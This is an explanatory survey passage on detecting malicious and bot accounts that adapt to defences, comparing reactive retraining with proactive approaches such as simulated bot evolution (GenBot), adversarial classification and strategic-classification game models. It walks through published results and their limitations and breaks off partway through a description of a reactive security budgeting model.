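# Reactive and proactive detection of malicious accounts that adapt to defences

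## Malicious accounts, detectors and how attackers adapt

A malicious account is an online account used for spam, fraud, covert influence or other abuse. It may be fake from the start or hijacked from a real person. Social media platforms look for these accounts with detectors, which are rules or trained models that label an account malicious or legitimate. The people behind malicious accounts respond by changing them until the detector labels them legitimate. Researchers call this evasion, and because of it, a detector's past accuracy can be a poor guide to its future accuracy.

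Computer scientists have studied how to detect adaptive malicious accounts since at least 2010, and they disagree about how a defender should approach the problem. A reactive defender waits until a new kind of attack appears, then builds or retrains a detector. A proactive defender tries to predict or simulate how attackers will adapt, and prepares the detector in advance. Arguably, defenders should focus less on timing and more on which evidence they use, relying on account properties that are very hard for an attacker to change.

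### What the accounts do and who runs them

Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025. Not all were malicious, since Meta also counts personal profiles made for businesses or pets as fake. But many serve spam campaigns and exist to make money, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. The count excludes the millions of sign-ups that the company blocks every day.

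Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes some of the operators. One network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages flooded Facebook groups with AI-generated pictures, told people who responded that they had won a prize, and then asked for a fee to release it. Meta traced the core of the network to individuals in Nigeria. About 5,000 Instagram accounts, most of them run from Uganda, posed as charities and animal rescuers. Other long-lived operators run covert political influence campaigns, such as the Russian campaign Doppelganger, which has split from one high-volume operation into several smaller ones after years of pressure from defenders.

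Other operators may only make accounts for other people to use deceptively. Meta disabled about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan. It believes the maker was storing them so that they would look old and respectable before they were used, probably by someone else, though it cannot rule out that the maker planned to use them too.

Many malicious accounts are social bots, which are accounts run wholly or partly by software. But many bots are harmless, such as those that post news, and some fraudsters type every message from their malicious accounts by hand. Published research focuses heavily on bots and on one platform. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (Rodič, 2025), a literature review, found that researchers most often studied Twitter, now X. The results of this research can be applied to hand-run fraud on Facebook only with some care.

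### From signals to a decision

A detector starts from signals, or "features" in machine learning. These are measurable properties of an account, such as its age, its number of followers, the share of its posts that contain links, or whether it runs on the same device as hundreds of others. In the most common design, engineers give a learning algorithm a large set of accounts that people have already labelled, and the algorithm learns how to combine the signals into a score. Facebook (2019) described its own system in roughly these terms. The system estimates the probability that an account is fake from signals about how someone created it and how they use it, and the company disables accounts for which that probability is high.

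The platform may automatically remove an account whose score is above a chosen cut-off, called the threshold. If the score is middling, the platform may send the account to a human reviewer or ask the owner to prove who they are, for instance by confirming a phone number. That takes a real person a minute, but it takes the operator of ten thousand accounts much longer. Facebook (2021) explained that it sets a high threshold for automatically removing hate speech because a lower one would also catch people who describe or condemn the abuse.

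As an example of how researchers measure the result, suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector flags 80 accounts, of which 60 are malicious.

- Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious: 60 out of 80, or 0.75. The other 20 are false positives, legitimate accounts that the detector has wrongly flagged.
- Recall is the share of malicious accounts that the detector flags: 60 out of 100, or 0.60.
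- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60), which comes to 0.67. It runs from 0 to 1 and is low whenever either of its two parts is low.

With a higher threshold, the detector might flag only 40 accounts, 38 of them malicious. Precision would rise to 0.95, but recall would drop to 0.38 and F1 to 0.54. Two innocent people would lose their accounts instead of twenty, but 62 malicious accounts would stay up instead of 40. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a platform has no particular reason to do so.

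Precision is also much easier to check than recall, because a company can review a sample of its own removals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average "enforcement precision" for content, rather than accounts, of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. To measure recall, a company would need to know what its detector missed, and no platform has a list of that.

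### The reactive and the proactive cycle

Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2018), in *From Reaction to Proaction*, drew the two approaches as cycles of five steps each. The reactive cycle describes, in their view, everything that the field had done until then:

1. Observation: someone notices suspicious behaviour on a platform.
2. Study: researchers work out what the accounts are doing.
3. Design: they build a detection technique around what they have learned.
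4. Detection: the new technique goes into use.
5. Evolution: the bots' developers adjust their accounts until the technique fails, and somebody has to start observing again.

Defenders who work this way are, as the paper puts it, "constantly one step behind", and the attackers have a largely free hand while observation, study and design go on. The proposed alternative moves the evolution into the laboratory:

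1. Model: researchers encode the behaviour of known bots as "digital DNA", a string of characters in which each character stands for one action by the account.
2. Simulation: a genetic algorithm breeds artificial bots from those strings. It recombines and randomly alters them, keeps the ones that best meet a chosen goal, and repeats this over many generations.
3. Evaluation: researchers run existing detectors on the artificial bots.
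4. Threat: they pick out the artificial bots most likely to go undetected.
5. Design: they build new detection techniques for those, before any real attacker has made the same change.

The 2018 paper was a two-page proposal without results, but in a later experiment, *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2019), simulated bots did escape the detectors of the day. The proposal's claims were also more modest than its talk of a revolution. Cresci and colleagues expected defenders to catch many new kinds of bot "from day 0", but thought the method was unlikely to defeat bots completely, and kept the reactive cycle as a fallback for anything the simulation did not predict. The proactive cycle also depends on the reactive one because its first step is to model bots that have already been observed. The main difference is that the attacker evolves the bots in the reactive cycle, while an algorithm standing in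 for the attacker evolves them in the proactive cycle. This helps only so far as the algorithm's bots and the attacker's evolve in similar directions.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, had already described the same pair of cycles for computer security in general. In the reactive cycle, the attacker analyses a defence and crafts an attack on it, and the designer then analyses the attack and devises a countermeasure. In the proactive cycle, the designer plays both roles before the system goes into service, repeatedly identifying relevant threats, simulating attacks and devising countermeasures where they seem necessary. The survey includes a broader range of reactive defences than the 2018 drawing suggests. One is frequent retraining of an existing model on newly collected attacks, which can make each cycle far shorter than designing a new technique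 from scratch would.

Their main example is email spam. Early filters checked the text of messages, so spammers misspelled telltale words and added innocent ones. In 2005 spammers began to put the whole message inside an attached image, which text filters could not analyse. Image spam was common in 2006 and 2007, and defenders responded with digital fingerprints of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added visual noise, like that in the distorted-letter puzzles websites use to block bots. Defenders moved on to classifiers trained on low-level visual properties. Image spam has since declined, though spammers have kept finding other tricks.

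The move to pictures is a difficult case for anyone who hopes to anticipate attackers. Misspelling a word changes a signal that the filter measures, and a simulation that shuffled words and letters might well have produced such misspellings. Putting the text in a picture bypassed all such signals, so a designer would have had to think of that tactic themselves.

### Three waves of bots on Twitter

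The standard history of adaptation on social media comes from Twitter. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) divides it into three waves. In the first, which lasted until around 2011, bots had few followers and little personal information, showed clear signs of automation, and sent the same messages repeatedly. Detectors could tell them from ordinary users by examining the profile and posts of one account at a time.

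Spammers then began to change the features that those detectors measured. *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers* (Yang, Harkreader and Gu, 2013; shorter version 2011) identified 2,060 spammers among about 486,000 accounts, mainly through the malicious links in their posts. Many of these spammers had inflated their follower counts, mixed harmless posts with their spam or varied its wording. The team rebuilt four published detectors and trained them on the new data. The best caught 78% of the spammers and the worst 61%, so the old signals were no longer enough even after retraining.

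Yang and colleagues added ten new signals to eight existing ones. They reasoned that a spammer controls its own behaviour but cannot make other people follow it back or make strangers follow one another. Several of the new signals therefore measured an account's place in the network, such as whether its neighbours were connected to each other and how popular the accounts it followed were. Others measured automated posting and how fast the account followed people. With one standard algorithm, the detector caught 74% of the spammers and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the other accounts when it used only the eight existing signals. With all eighteen, it caught 85% and wrongly flagged 0.4%, for an F1 of 0.90.

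The team also tried to predict which signals would last. They defined a signal's robustness as the cost to a spammer of evading it minus the profit from doing so, and rated 16 of 24 signals as low. They rated account age as high because nobody can backdate an account. The dormant accounts that Meta found in Pakistan look like a large-scale attempt to get around this by creating accounts early and letting them age.

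The team reported 88.6% precision on 3,500 fresh, unlabelled accounts, counting 62 of the 70 accounts the detector flagged as correct. Only 37 of those 62 posted spam. The other 25 were suspicious promotional advertisers, which the team had chosen not to treat as spammers when labelling its first dataset. By that stricter standard, precision was only 53%.

The bots of the third wave looked like people. *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) describes nearly a thousand that promoted a candidate in a mayoral election in Rome, whose campaign had hired a social media marketing firm. The accounts used stolen photographs and invented biographies, and had thousands of followers. On most days they posted a few quotations, songs or videos, but whenever the candidate posted something, they all reposted it within minutes. Another group of 3,457 bots promoted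 a mobile app, and a further 464 advertised products on Amazon, again among harmless posts.

When the researchers checked, Twitter had suspended fewer than 5% of the accounts in any of these groups, compared with 99% of a group of crude scam-link spammers and 73.5% of some fake followers the researchers had bought. Twitter had also missed older bots, suspending only 8.6% of the 1,000 spam accounts, dating back to 2009, that Yang and colleagues had used to train their detector.

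People did no better than Twitter. Cresci and colleagues recruited 247 Twitter users through a crowdsourcing site and had at least three of them judge each account. The majority verdict was right for 92% of genuine accounts, 91% of older spambots and under 24% of social spambots. The 91% is a little inflated, because the researchers kept only contributors who had passed a test that included older spambots. The same screening makes the failure on social spambots more striking, since these contributors could recognise the older kind.

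The researchers then compared detection methods on two test sets, each with equal numbers of genuine accounts and social spambots. BotOrNot was a public tool from Indiana University that used more than 1,000 signals.

| Method | Rome bots: precision | Recall | F1 | Amazon bots: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's own measures | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 1.00 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
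| Human judges | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| BotOrNot | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Yang and colleagues' detector | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Clustering on 126 signals, mostly from text | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Grouping accounts by similar links, hashtags, mentions and reposts | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Grouping accounts by digital DNA | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

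Yang and colleagues designed their detector for evolving spammers, and it caught 85% of them, but only 17% of the Rome bots and 41% of the Amazon bots. The two methods at the bottom of the table did far better. They look for groups of accounts that behave suspiciously alike, on the theory that a large set of bots with a common purpose will leave traces of coordination, however human each bot appears.

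Both findings have limitations. The researchers trained Yang and colleagues' detector on its original data, so the test shows how much an old detector's performance can decline, but not how well the same signals would have worked after retraining. They had also labelled the social spambots by comparing accounts with one another and looking for similarities, which gives an advantage to group methods that do the same. The digital DNA method was also their own. And BotOrNot, a detector of the older type that judges accounts one at a time, caught 95% of the Amazon bots.

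The social spambots date on average from between 2011 and 2014, earlier than the "2016 onwards" that Cresci gives for the third wave, so the waves are better read as levels of sophistication than as periods. None of these bots used a modern language model to write its posts. The figures are evidence that attackers adapted and that detectors became less effective over time, but they are too old to indicate how well any platform detects bots today.

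### Adaptation and ordinary change

A detector can also become less accurate when attackers have changed nothing. People start posting in new ways, the platform becomes popular in another country, or an election changes what people talk about, and the signals drift away from the values in the model's training data. Cresci names two assumptions behind most machine learning that help to separate this drift from evasion. Stationarity is the assumption that the data a model processes in use resemble its training data, and neutrality is the assumption that nobody is trying to fool it. Ordinary change violates only stationarity, whereas deliberate adaptation violates both assumptions.

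Ordinary change and adaptation need different remedies. New slang would spread whether or not a detector existed, so retraining on recent data repairs the damage until habits shift again. Adaptation is a response to the detector itself, and attackers can then respond to each repair. If ordinary change caused most of a detector's decay, simulating attackers who adapt would bring little benefit.

Deliberate evasion is harder to identify in real data than the history of the three waves suggests. Yang and colleagues supported their account of evasion by showing that the spammers earlier detectors missed resembled ordinary accounts in follower counts and similar signals. But a detector that relies on follower counts will always miss spammers with normal-looking counts, whether or not they arranged them on purpose. The open trade in followers, which the team also documented, is better evidence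 of intent. Yang and colleagues had also trained their detector on accounts that spread malicious links, whereas the Rome bots existed to amplify a politician. Some of the detector's drop in performance on the Rome bots may therefore reflect the arrival of new operators with a different purpose, rather than old ones who had learned to hide.

The order of events can help identify adaptation. Meta reports that better detection helped cut user reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities by over 80%, and that as its defences improved, scammers turned to posing as doctors, soldiers and financial advisers, whose identities victims find harder to check. This looks like adaptation because the shift closely followed the defence and moved away from exactly what it covers, although this is Meta's interpretation of its own data.

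### Two meanings of "proactive"

Platforms use the word "proactive" in a different sense. Meta's *Proactive rate* page defines the rate for fake accounts as the number of disabled accounts that Meta found and acted on before any user reported them, divided by the number of all accounts it disabled for being fake. The rate measures whether Meta acted before users reported an account, not whether it anticipated how attackers would adapt. A platform could train a detector only on last year's attacks, remove every account it flags before anyone reports it, and publish a proactive rate of 100% while still following the reactive cycle that Cresci and colleagues describe.

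The rate also doesn't measure how much a platform catches. Meta notes that the figure reflects neither how long it took to find a violation nor the violations it missed. An account that Meta never detects and nobody reports is absent from both the numerator and the denominator. Finding accounts before users report them is also a weak standard when users don't know that anything is wrong. Many donors to the fake charities on Instagram, for example, never learned that they had paid a fraudster.

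Meta told the UK committee that its proactive rate for fake accounts on Facebook was 99.9% in the last quarter of 2025. In a report under the European Union's code on disinformation, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people worldwide that quarter, up from about 4% the quarter before.

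## The case for anticipating attackers

A new attack works until somebody has studied it. Cresci and colleagues argued in 2018 that the reactive cycle makes this delay unavoidable. Defenders cannot study behaviour that no account has yet shown, or design a detector for behaviour they have not studied. Working faster can only shorten the delay. Defenders could use simulations to study a tactic before it has any victims.

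As evidence for anticipating attackers, Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2021) noted in *Adversarial machine learning for protecting against online manipulation* that signals like those of Yang and colleagues, which had seemed to expose the more sophisticated bots, soon stopped working well.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, had already made a related argument about how engineers test detectors. Engineers usually hold back part of the collected data and measure the detector's accuracy on it. That accuracy predicts later performance only if stationarity holds, and attackers have a strong incentive to break it. The paper recommends a "what-if" analysis before a detector goes into service. The designer writes down what an attacker wants, what they know about the detector and which signals they can change, then alters the test data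 accordingly and measures again.

Researchers trained eight spam filters, combining two learning algorithms with four vocabulary sizes, from 1,000 to 20,000 words. On unaltered email they performed about equally well, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer any of them. Then a simulated spammer began to add innocent words to each message and disguise words typical of spam. After 30 to 50 changes, depending on the filter, all the spam got through. But some filters declined much faster than others, and one of the two with the largest vocabulary held up clearly best.

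A second test concerned login systems that check both a face and a fingerprint. At a setting that normally admits 0.1% of impostors, a perfect copy of the face alone raised the share admitted to 10%, and a perfect copy of the fingerprint alone raised it to about 70%. Many engineers had believed that an impostor would have to fake both. Biggio and his co-authors acknowledged that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic.

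Both experiments found weaknesses that ordinary testing had missed, and a designer could have acted on them before launch. Neither required much foresight, though, because spammers were already adding and disguising words, and people had already made fake fingerprints. The experiments are good evidence for testing a detector against known tactics, but weaker evidence that a designer can predict unknown ones.

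### What its supporters concede

Advocates of anticipating attackers do not expect to stop them completely. Biggio and colleagues wrote that anticipation "typically improves security by delaying each step" of the reactive arms race, because attackers need more time, skill and money to find a weakness. This delay can be very valuable. For example, if attackers need two months to get round each new detector and defenders then need one month to repair it, the detector works two-thirds of the time. If anticipation extends the two months to five, the detector works five-sixths of the time, even though attackers still beat every version.

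In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Cresci and colleagues wrote that falling back on the reactive cycle when a simulation misses an attack would come "at no additional cost". This seems too optimistic, because a platform that wants a working fallback has to keep paying for analysts, user reports and retraining as well as simulations.

Preparing for future attacks can also make a detector less accurate now. Biggio and Roli explain that training against simulated attacks, or rejecting anything far from the training data, tends to draw a tighter boundary around the legitimate examples, which leaves out unusual but legitimate cases. On a social platform, those cases would be real people who lose their accounts as a precaution against an attack that may never happen.

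Their survey also describes how a simulated attack can mislead the defender who runs it. A simulation tests a detector only against the attacks that its designers thought of. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it with the most aggressive strategy they could think of. Only 0.025% of the malicious files got through, and they suspected that the detector resisted the attack because it was nonlinear. But their attack was better suited to linear detectors. Biggio, Roli and others then developed an attack for nonlinear detectors, and Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that PDF detectors of this kind were vulnerable.

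In their survey, Biggio and Roli accept that this problem has no complete solution. A designer can model only the attacks that somebody can describe, and they call the remaining, unpredictable attacks "unknown unknowns". They also grant that reacting is sometimes more convenient and more effective than a purely proactive defence.

### The spam filter game

Anticipating attackers systematically requires a theory of what they will do. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) supplied one in *Adversarial Classification* by treating spam filtering as a two-player game.

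The spammer in the game is rational, and weighs the cost *W*(*x*, *x*′) of turning message *x* into *x*′ against the gain Δ*U* from getting a message past the filter. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost *x*′ that the filter accepts and makes the change only if *W*(*x*, *x*′) < Δ*U*. For example, a spammer will not disguise an advertisement so thoroughly that it no longer sells anything.

The filter was a common type called naive Bayes. It gives every word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate email, and flags the message if the weights add up to more than a threshold. The spammer therefore has to bring the total below the threshold with the least effort. If the spammer can only add words, and every word takes the same effort to add, the best plan is to start with the words that have the most negative weights.

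The defender's answer is to work backwards from this plan. For each message that arrives, the prepared filter calculates how likely a spammer is to have produced it, either by leaving a message as it was or by disguising a different one:

*P*′(*x*′ | spam) = the sum of *P*(*x* | spam) over every original *x* that the spammer would turn into *x*′

An innocent-looking message then becomes suspicious if it is exactly what a cheaply disguised spam message would look like.

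Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to a message or replace up to 20 with synonyms. The results below are for filters that treat a false positive as ten times as bad as a missed spam message.

| Simulated attack | Ordinary filter: spam missed (of 481) | False positives | Prepared filter: spam missed (of 481) | False positives |
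|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

The attack with added words completely defeated the ordinary filter, and the prepared filter avoided all of that damage. But this is close to a best case, because each player knew the other's costs, the spammer assumed the filter was an ordinary one, and the test used the exact attack that the researchers had designed the prepared filter to counter.

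The lower number of false positives also arises because the prepared filter accepts obvious spam that a spammer could easily have disguised, on the grounds that a rational spammer would have disguised it. This lets through a few legitimate messages that happen to look like spam, but the formula also implies that a spammer who kept sending undisguised messages would get them through. A defender could prevent this by running the ordinary filter alongside the prepared one, but would then have the ordinary filter's false positives too. It is therefore safer to add a prediction to an existing defence than to replace the defence with it.

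Dalvi and colleagues then let the two sides keep responding to each other. When the spammer could add words, the two sides never reached a stable state. The words the spammer added to look innocent became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. Once they looked innocent again, the spammer went back to them. The prepared filter beat the ordinary one in every round, but its performance swung between two levels. Dalvi and colleagues concluded that such systems "will always require regular human intervention".

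### Choosing a detector that survives the response

The prepared filter is the best response to one predicted attack, but the spammer has not yet seen the filter. Later models address this by having the defender commit to a detector first, knowing that attackers will learn how it works and choose their best response. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. According to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), Brückner and Scheffer were among the first to apply it to this problem, in 2011, and they were also motivated by spam filtering.

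Suppose a malicious account is worth 5 to its owner, and a platform must choose between two signals. Signal A catches 95% of today's malicious accounts and costs an owner 1 to alter. Signal B catches only 70% but costs 8 to alter. Both wrongly flag the same number of legitimate users.

| Signal | Caught today | Cost of altering it | What the owner keeps after altering it | Caught after owners respond |
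|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0% |
| B | 70% | 8 | 5 − 8 = −3 | 70% |

An owner who does nothing about a flagged account is left with 0. If the platform uses A, every owner whose account it would flag does better to pay 1 to escape and keep 4, so A soon catches nobody. If the platform uses B, escaping would cost more than the account is worth, so owners give up their flagged accounts and B goes on catching 70%. A test on past data would favour A, but B is the better choice once attackers respond. Yang and colleagues' measure of robustness, cost minus profit, also ranks B higher, at +3 compared with −4 for A.

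The answer depends on the numbers, and several of them are hard to know in practice.

- **The value of an account.** If an account is worth 10, its owner can pay 8 to alter B and still keep 2, so B fails as well. A signal that stops cheap spam may not stop a well-funded influence campaign.
- **The share of owners who respond.** If only a fraction *p* of them do, A catches 95% × (1 − *p*). That is more than 70% as long as *p* is below about 0.26, so A is the better signal against attackers who are mostly careless or slow.
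- **The time they take.** If all owners respond, but only after a delay, A catches more accounts overall if it works for at least 74% of the period that the platform cares about.
- **Whether the platform can use both.** A detector that flags an account on either signal catches at least 95% today and still catches 70% after owners respond. The drawback is that A continues to flag legitimate users after it has stopped catching malicious ones.

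The last three points show why a platform might reasonably use a signal it expects to lose, provided it drops the signal in time.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, put the commit-first game into the general form on which later papers build. It has three steps:

1. The defender publishes a classifier *f*, which gives every possible account either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
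2. The owner of account *x* turns it into the version *y* that makes *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*) as large as possible, where *c* is the cost of the change. Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so the owner makes a change only if the cheapest accepted version costs less than 2.
3. The defender scores a point whenever the label of the altered account is the correct label for the original one.

The defender then looks for the *f* with the highest expected score, taking the owners' responses into account. Sometimes the solution is just to raise the threshold. Suppose a platform wants to accept accounts with a reputation score above 10, each extra point takes the owner one unit of effort, and acceptance is worth two units to the owner. If the platform sets the threshold at 10, owners whose accounts start just above 8 will raise their scores to pass. If it sets the threshold at 12, only the accounts it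 wants, those that start above 10, will pass.

Honest users can also respond in this model. In the example, one with a score of 11 has to buy another point to get in. The defender's score measures only accuracy and leaves out this expense, which a real platform would have to consider.

Raising the bar works when costs are what the paper calls separable, and for such costs Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that come as close as desired to the best possible score. For costs in general, they proved that no efficient method can get close to the best score in every case unless P = NP, which would mean that a huge class of apparently hard problems is easy. Separability is also rather unrealistic. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* points out that it implies that, of any two accounts, at least one could be turned into the other for free. Neither change is free between an old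 account with few followers and a new one with many, because the old account's owner would have to buy followers and the new account's owner would have to wait for years.

Hardt and colleagues also ran an experiment with 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. The researchers used 15 signals and gave each a rough score for how much changing it would burden a spammer. Removing a web link, for instance, scored ten times as high as adding words, because the link is often the whole purpose of the message. They then compared their classifier with a standard one that did not account for attackers, while simulated spammers altered their reviews in response to each classifier.

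Their classifier was more accurate than the standard one even when the spammers made only small changes, and even when the costs it relied on were partly wrong. The second result is encouraging because defenders will never know attackers' costs exactly. Mixing the two classifiers often balanced accuracy and resistance to gaming very well. But the simulated spammers could only adjust the model's 15 signals, so the experiment could not represent a change like the move to image spam.

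A defender also needs a way to estimate attackers' costs. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a defender who knows neither these costs nor what the attackers' accounts looked like before they altered them. The defender deploys a series of classifiers and learns from how attackers respond. The paper measures success by Stackelberg regret, the gap between the defender's average loss and the average loss under the best single classifier, given how attackers would have responded to it. As this regret approaches zero, the defender does about as well on average as if they had committed to that classifier from the start.

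This method requires observing how real attackers respond, so it is still partly reactive. Most of the theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that everyone has the same costs and that the defender knows them. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) still describes these assumptions as typical.

The models also assume that attackers know how the detector works, whereas platforms try to keep this secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a lasting defence, because details leak and outsiders can often work out the rules from the detector's decisions. Someone who runs thousands of accounts and sees which ones are removed is well placed to do that.

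### GenBot

These models describe how rational attackers should behave, but they don't generate malicious accounts for a defender to study. *Better Safe Than Sorry* tried to generate social bots for this purpose with a program called GenBot.

The researchers first needed accounts that were certainly human, so they contacted random Twitter users, asked them simple questions and checked the answers by hand. This gave them 3,474 accounts. They encoded each account's last 2,000 actions as digital DNA, a string with one letter for an original post, another for a reply and a third for a repost. The string leaves out what the account posted, when, and whom it followed.

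Next they measured how alike the accounts in a group are by finding the longest common substring, which is the longest unbroken run of actions that two or more accounts share. In the example strings PPRSP, SPRSS and RSPPP, P stands for a post, R for a reply and S for a repost (sharing someone else's post). The longest run that at least two of the strings share has three letters, such as PRS. The longest that all three share has two, such as RS. Plotting this length for two accounts, three accounts and so on up to the whole group gives a curve that falls from left to right. Bots that follow a common script share long runs, so their curve stays high for longer than that of a human group.

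GenBot's task was to produce a group of synthetic accounts with the same curve as the humans. It worked on 30 candidate groups at once, and every account began as the same artificial sequence: 1,000 actions of one type, followed by 500 of each of the other two. In each generation the program did the following:

1. It changed a few randomly chosen actions, with a preference for turning replies and reposts into original posts, since people post more often than they do the other two.
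2. It swapped accounts between groups.
3. It cut the sequences of two accounts and joined the pieces, sometimes after reversing one of them.
4. It kept a change only if the group's curve moved closer to the human curve.

To measure closeness, the program used a symmetrical version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. If *P* is the human curve and *Q* the synthetic one, both treated as distributions, the distance is

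*D*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ [ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*Q*) + Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*P*) ]

which is zero when the curves are identical. The researchers let the program run for 20,000 generations and repeated the whole experiment five times.

The imitation was good. The area under the synthetic curve, which summarises how similar the group's accounts are to each other, came within 3% of the human figure. Earlier methods, which shuffled or resampled real users' actions, produced areas 49% to 75% too small. When the researchers split the humans in half and bred a new set of bots for each half, the areas came within 13% and 7% of the human figures. The synthetic curve fitted worst at its tail, which covers the runs shared by nearly all the accounts.

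The researchers then mixed synthetic bots with real people's accounts and ran existing detectors on the mixture. These included their own digital DNA method and the mostly text-based clustering method that had done poorly in their 2017 comparison.

| Detector | Ordinary bots: precision | Recall | F1 | Evolved bots: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital DNA | 1.000 | 0.858 | 0.923 | 0.512 | 0.210 | 0.298 |
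| Clustering | 0.555 | 0.358 | 0.435 | 0.720 | 0.360 | 0.480 |

The digital DNA method had been one of the best available, but it missed 79% of the evolved bots. Its overall accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as random guessing. Another detector, a statistical method from 2013, was 49.5% accurate.

Finally, the researchers looked for anything that might still give the bots away. The bots looked human as a group, but each one's sequence of actions was too random. The researchers measured this with normalised entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p* / log 3, where the *p*'s are the shares of the three types of action. It is 0 for an account that only does one thing and 1 for an account that does all three equally often. An account whose activity is 65% posts, 20% replies and 15% reposts scores about 0.81. The human accounts averaged 0.8, and the evolved bots averaged about 1. The researchers suggested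 that detectors should also consider entropy, before any real attacker builds bots like these.

### Testing GenBot's claims

GenBot found a serious weakness in a leading detector without waiting for an attacker to exploit it, as promised in the 2018 proposal. But some of the paper's other claims are weaker than they look.

The clustering method detected both kinds of bot poorly, but it did slightly better on the evolved bots than on ordinary ones, with an F1 of 0.480 against 0.435. The paper nevertheless describes the evolved bots as escaping detection in general. Its text also gives them a mean F1 of about 0.26, but their scores in the table average 0.39.

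The comparison with ordinary bots also has a problem, because its two baselines seem to come from different tests. The digital DNA method's scores for ordinary bots match its 2017 results on the Amazon bots, while the clustering method's scores match its results on the Rome bots. If both baselines came from the Amazon bots, the clustering method would have improved from 0.37 to 0.48. If both came from the Rome bots, the digital DNA method would have fallen further, from 0.98 to 0.30.

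The digital DNA method's poor result is also unsurprising. The method finds bots by looking for unusually long shared runs of actions, and GenBot evolved its accounts over 20,000 generations to make those runs the same length as in a human group. The drop shows that an attacker who knew this method could defeat it, at least in theory, but it provides little evidence about detectors that use other signals. The clustering method and the statistical detector both rely on the content of posts. GenBot's accounts are strings of actions with no content, so those two detectors' scores are hard to interpret.

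GenBot's design gives little reason to think that it predicts how real bots will change. The 2018 proposal was to start from the behaviour of known bots, but the experiment started from an artificial sequence. The score that guided the evolution rewarded only resemblance to people and did not require the accounts to do anything useful for their owner. The paper says that one could add such a requirement, for example that the bots must repost a client's messages. The experiment also put no penalty on changes, so GenBot keeps making them for as long as they bring the group closer to the human curve. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game does face a penalty, and so makes the least penalised change that works and then stops. A real operator would probably also stop much sooner than GenBot, with bots that look quite different.

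The entropy signal has similar weaknesses. The researchers compared average values but did not build a detector that used entropy, so the paper reports no precision or recall for it. Part of the difference may also come from how the experiment began. A sequence with half its actions of one type and a quarter of each of two others has a normalised entropy of about 0.95, so the synthetic accounts were already more random than the average person before they evolved. Real bots that started with regular habits might never show the same excess entropy.

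Even if real bots did show the entropy signal, their owners could change the mix of posts, replies and reposts with little effort, so entropy looks like signal A in the worked example. The researchers did not test entropy against an attacker who knew about it. They could have done so by adding it to the score that guides GenBot and running the program again. One pass through the proactive cycle produces a new signal, but a defender would need several to learn whether it lasts.

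The researchers themselves called the entropy test limited in scope. In their 2021 review, Cresci and colleagues also listed GenBot among early attempts that used ad hoc methods and suited only specific detectors. They saw more promise in newer systems that generate many artificial bots and train detectors on them.

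## The case for learning from attacks as they happen

GenBot's designers had to guess how bots would evolve. A defender who waits for real attacks doesn't have to guess, because attackers show which tactics they find worthwhile. But the first attacks succeed. Whether waiting costs too much is partly an economic question, and two models from 2009 and 2010 suggest that it often doesn't. Both describe how an organisation should spend its security budget. Neither includes a detector or an online account, so only some of their results apply to account detection.

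### A rule for moving the budget

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) models a security manager who cannot afford to fix every weakness in a system. It describes the system as an attack graph. Each point in the graph is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each arrow is a step that takes the attacker from one state to another. An attack is a path from a fixed starting point, and the attacker collects the reward attached to every state on the path. Someone who breaks into a web server, and from there into a database of card numbers, collects the rewards for both.

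The defender has a budget *B* to divide among the steps. In this model, spending money on a step never blocks it, but it does make the step more expensive to use. If the defender spends *d* on a step, the attacker pays *d*/*w* each time they use it, where *w* is the step's "attack surface", a measure of how hard it is to defend. The attacker's profit is the rewards minus these costs. Their return on attack is the rewards divided by the costs:

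return on attack = payoff / cost

The defender wants to push these figures down until attackers find something better to do. The two sides play many rounds, and each round has four stages:

1. The defender divides the budget among the steps.
2. The attacker, who knows how the defender has divided it, chooses a path.
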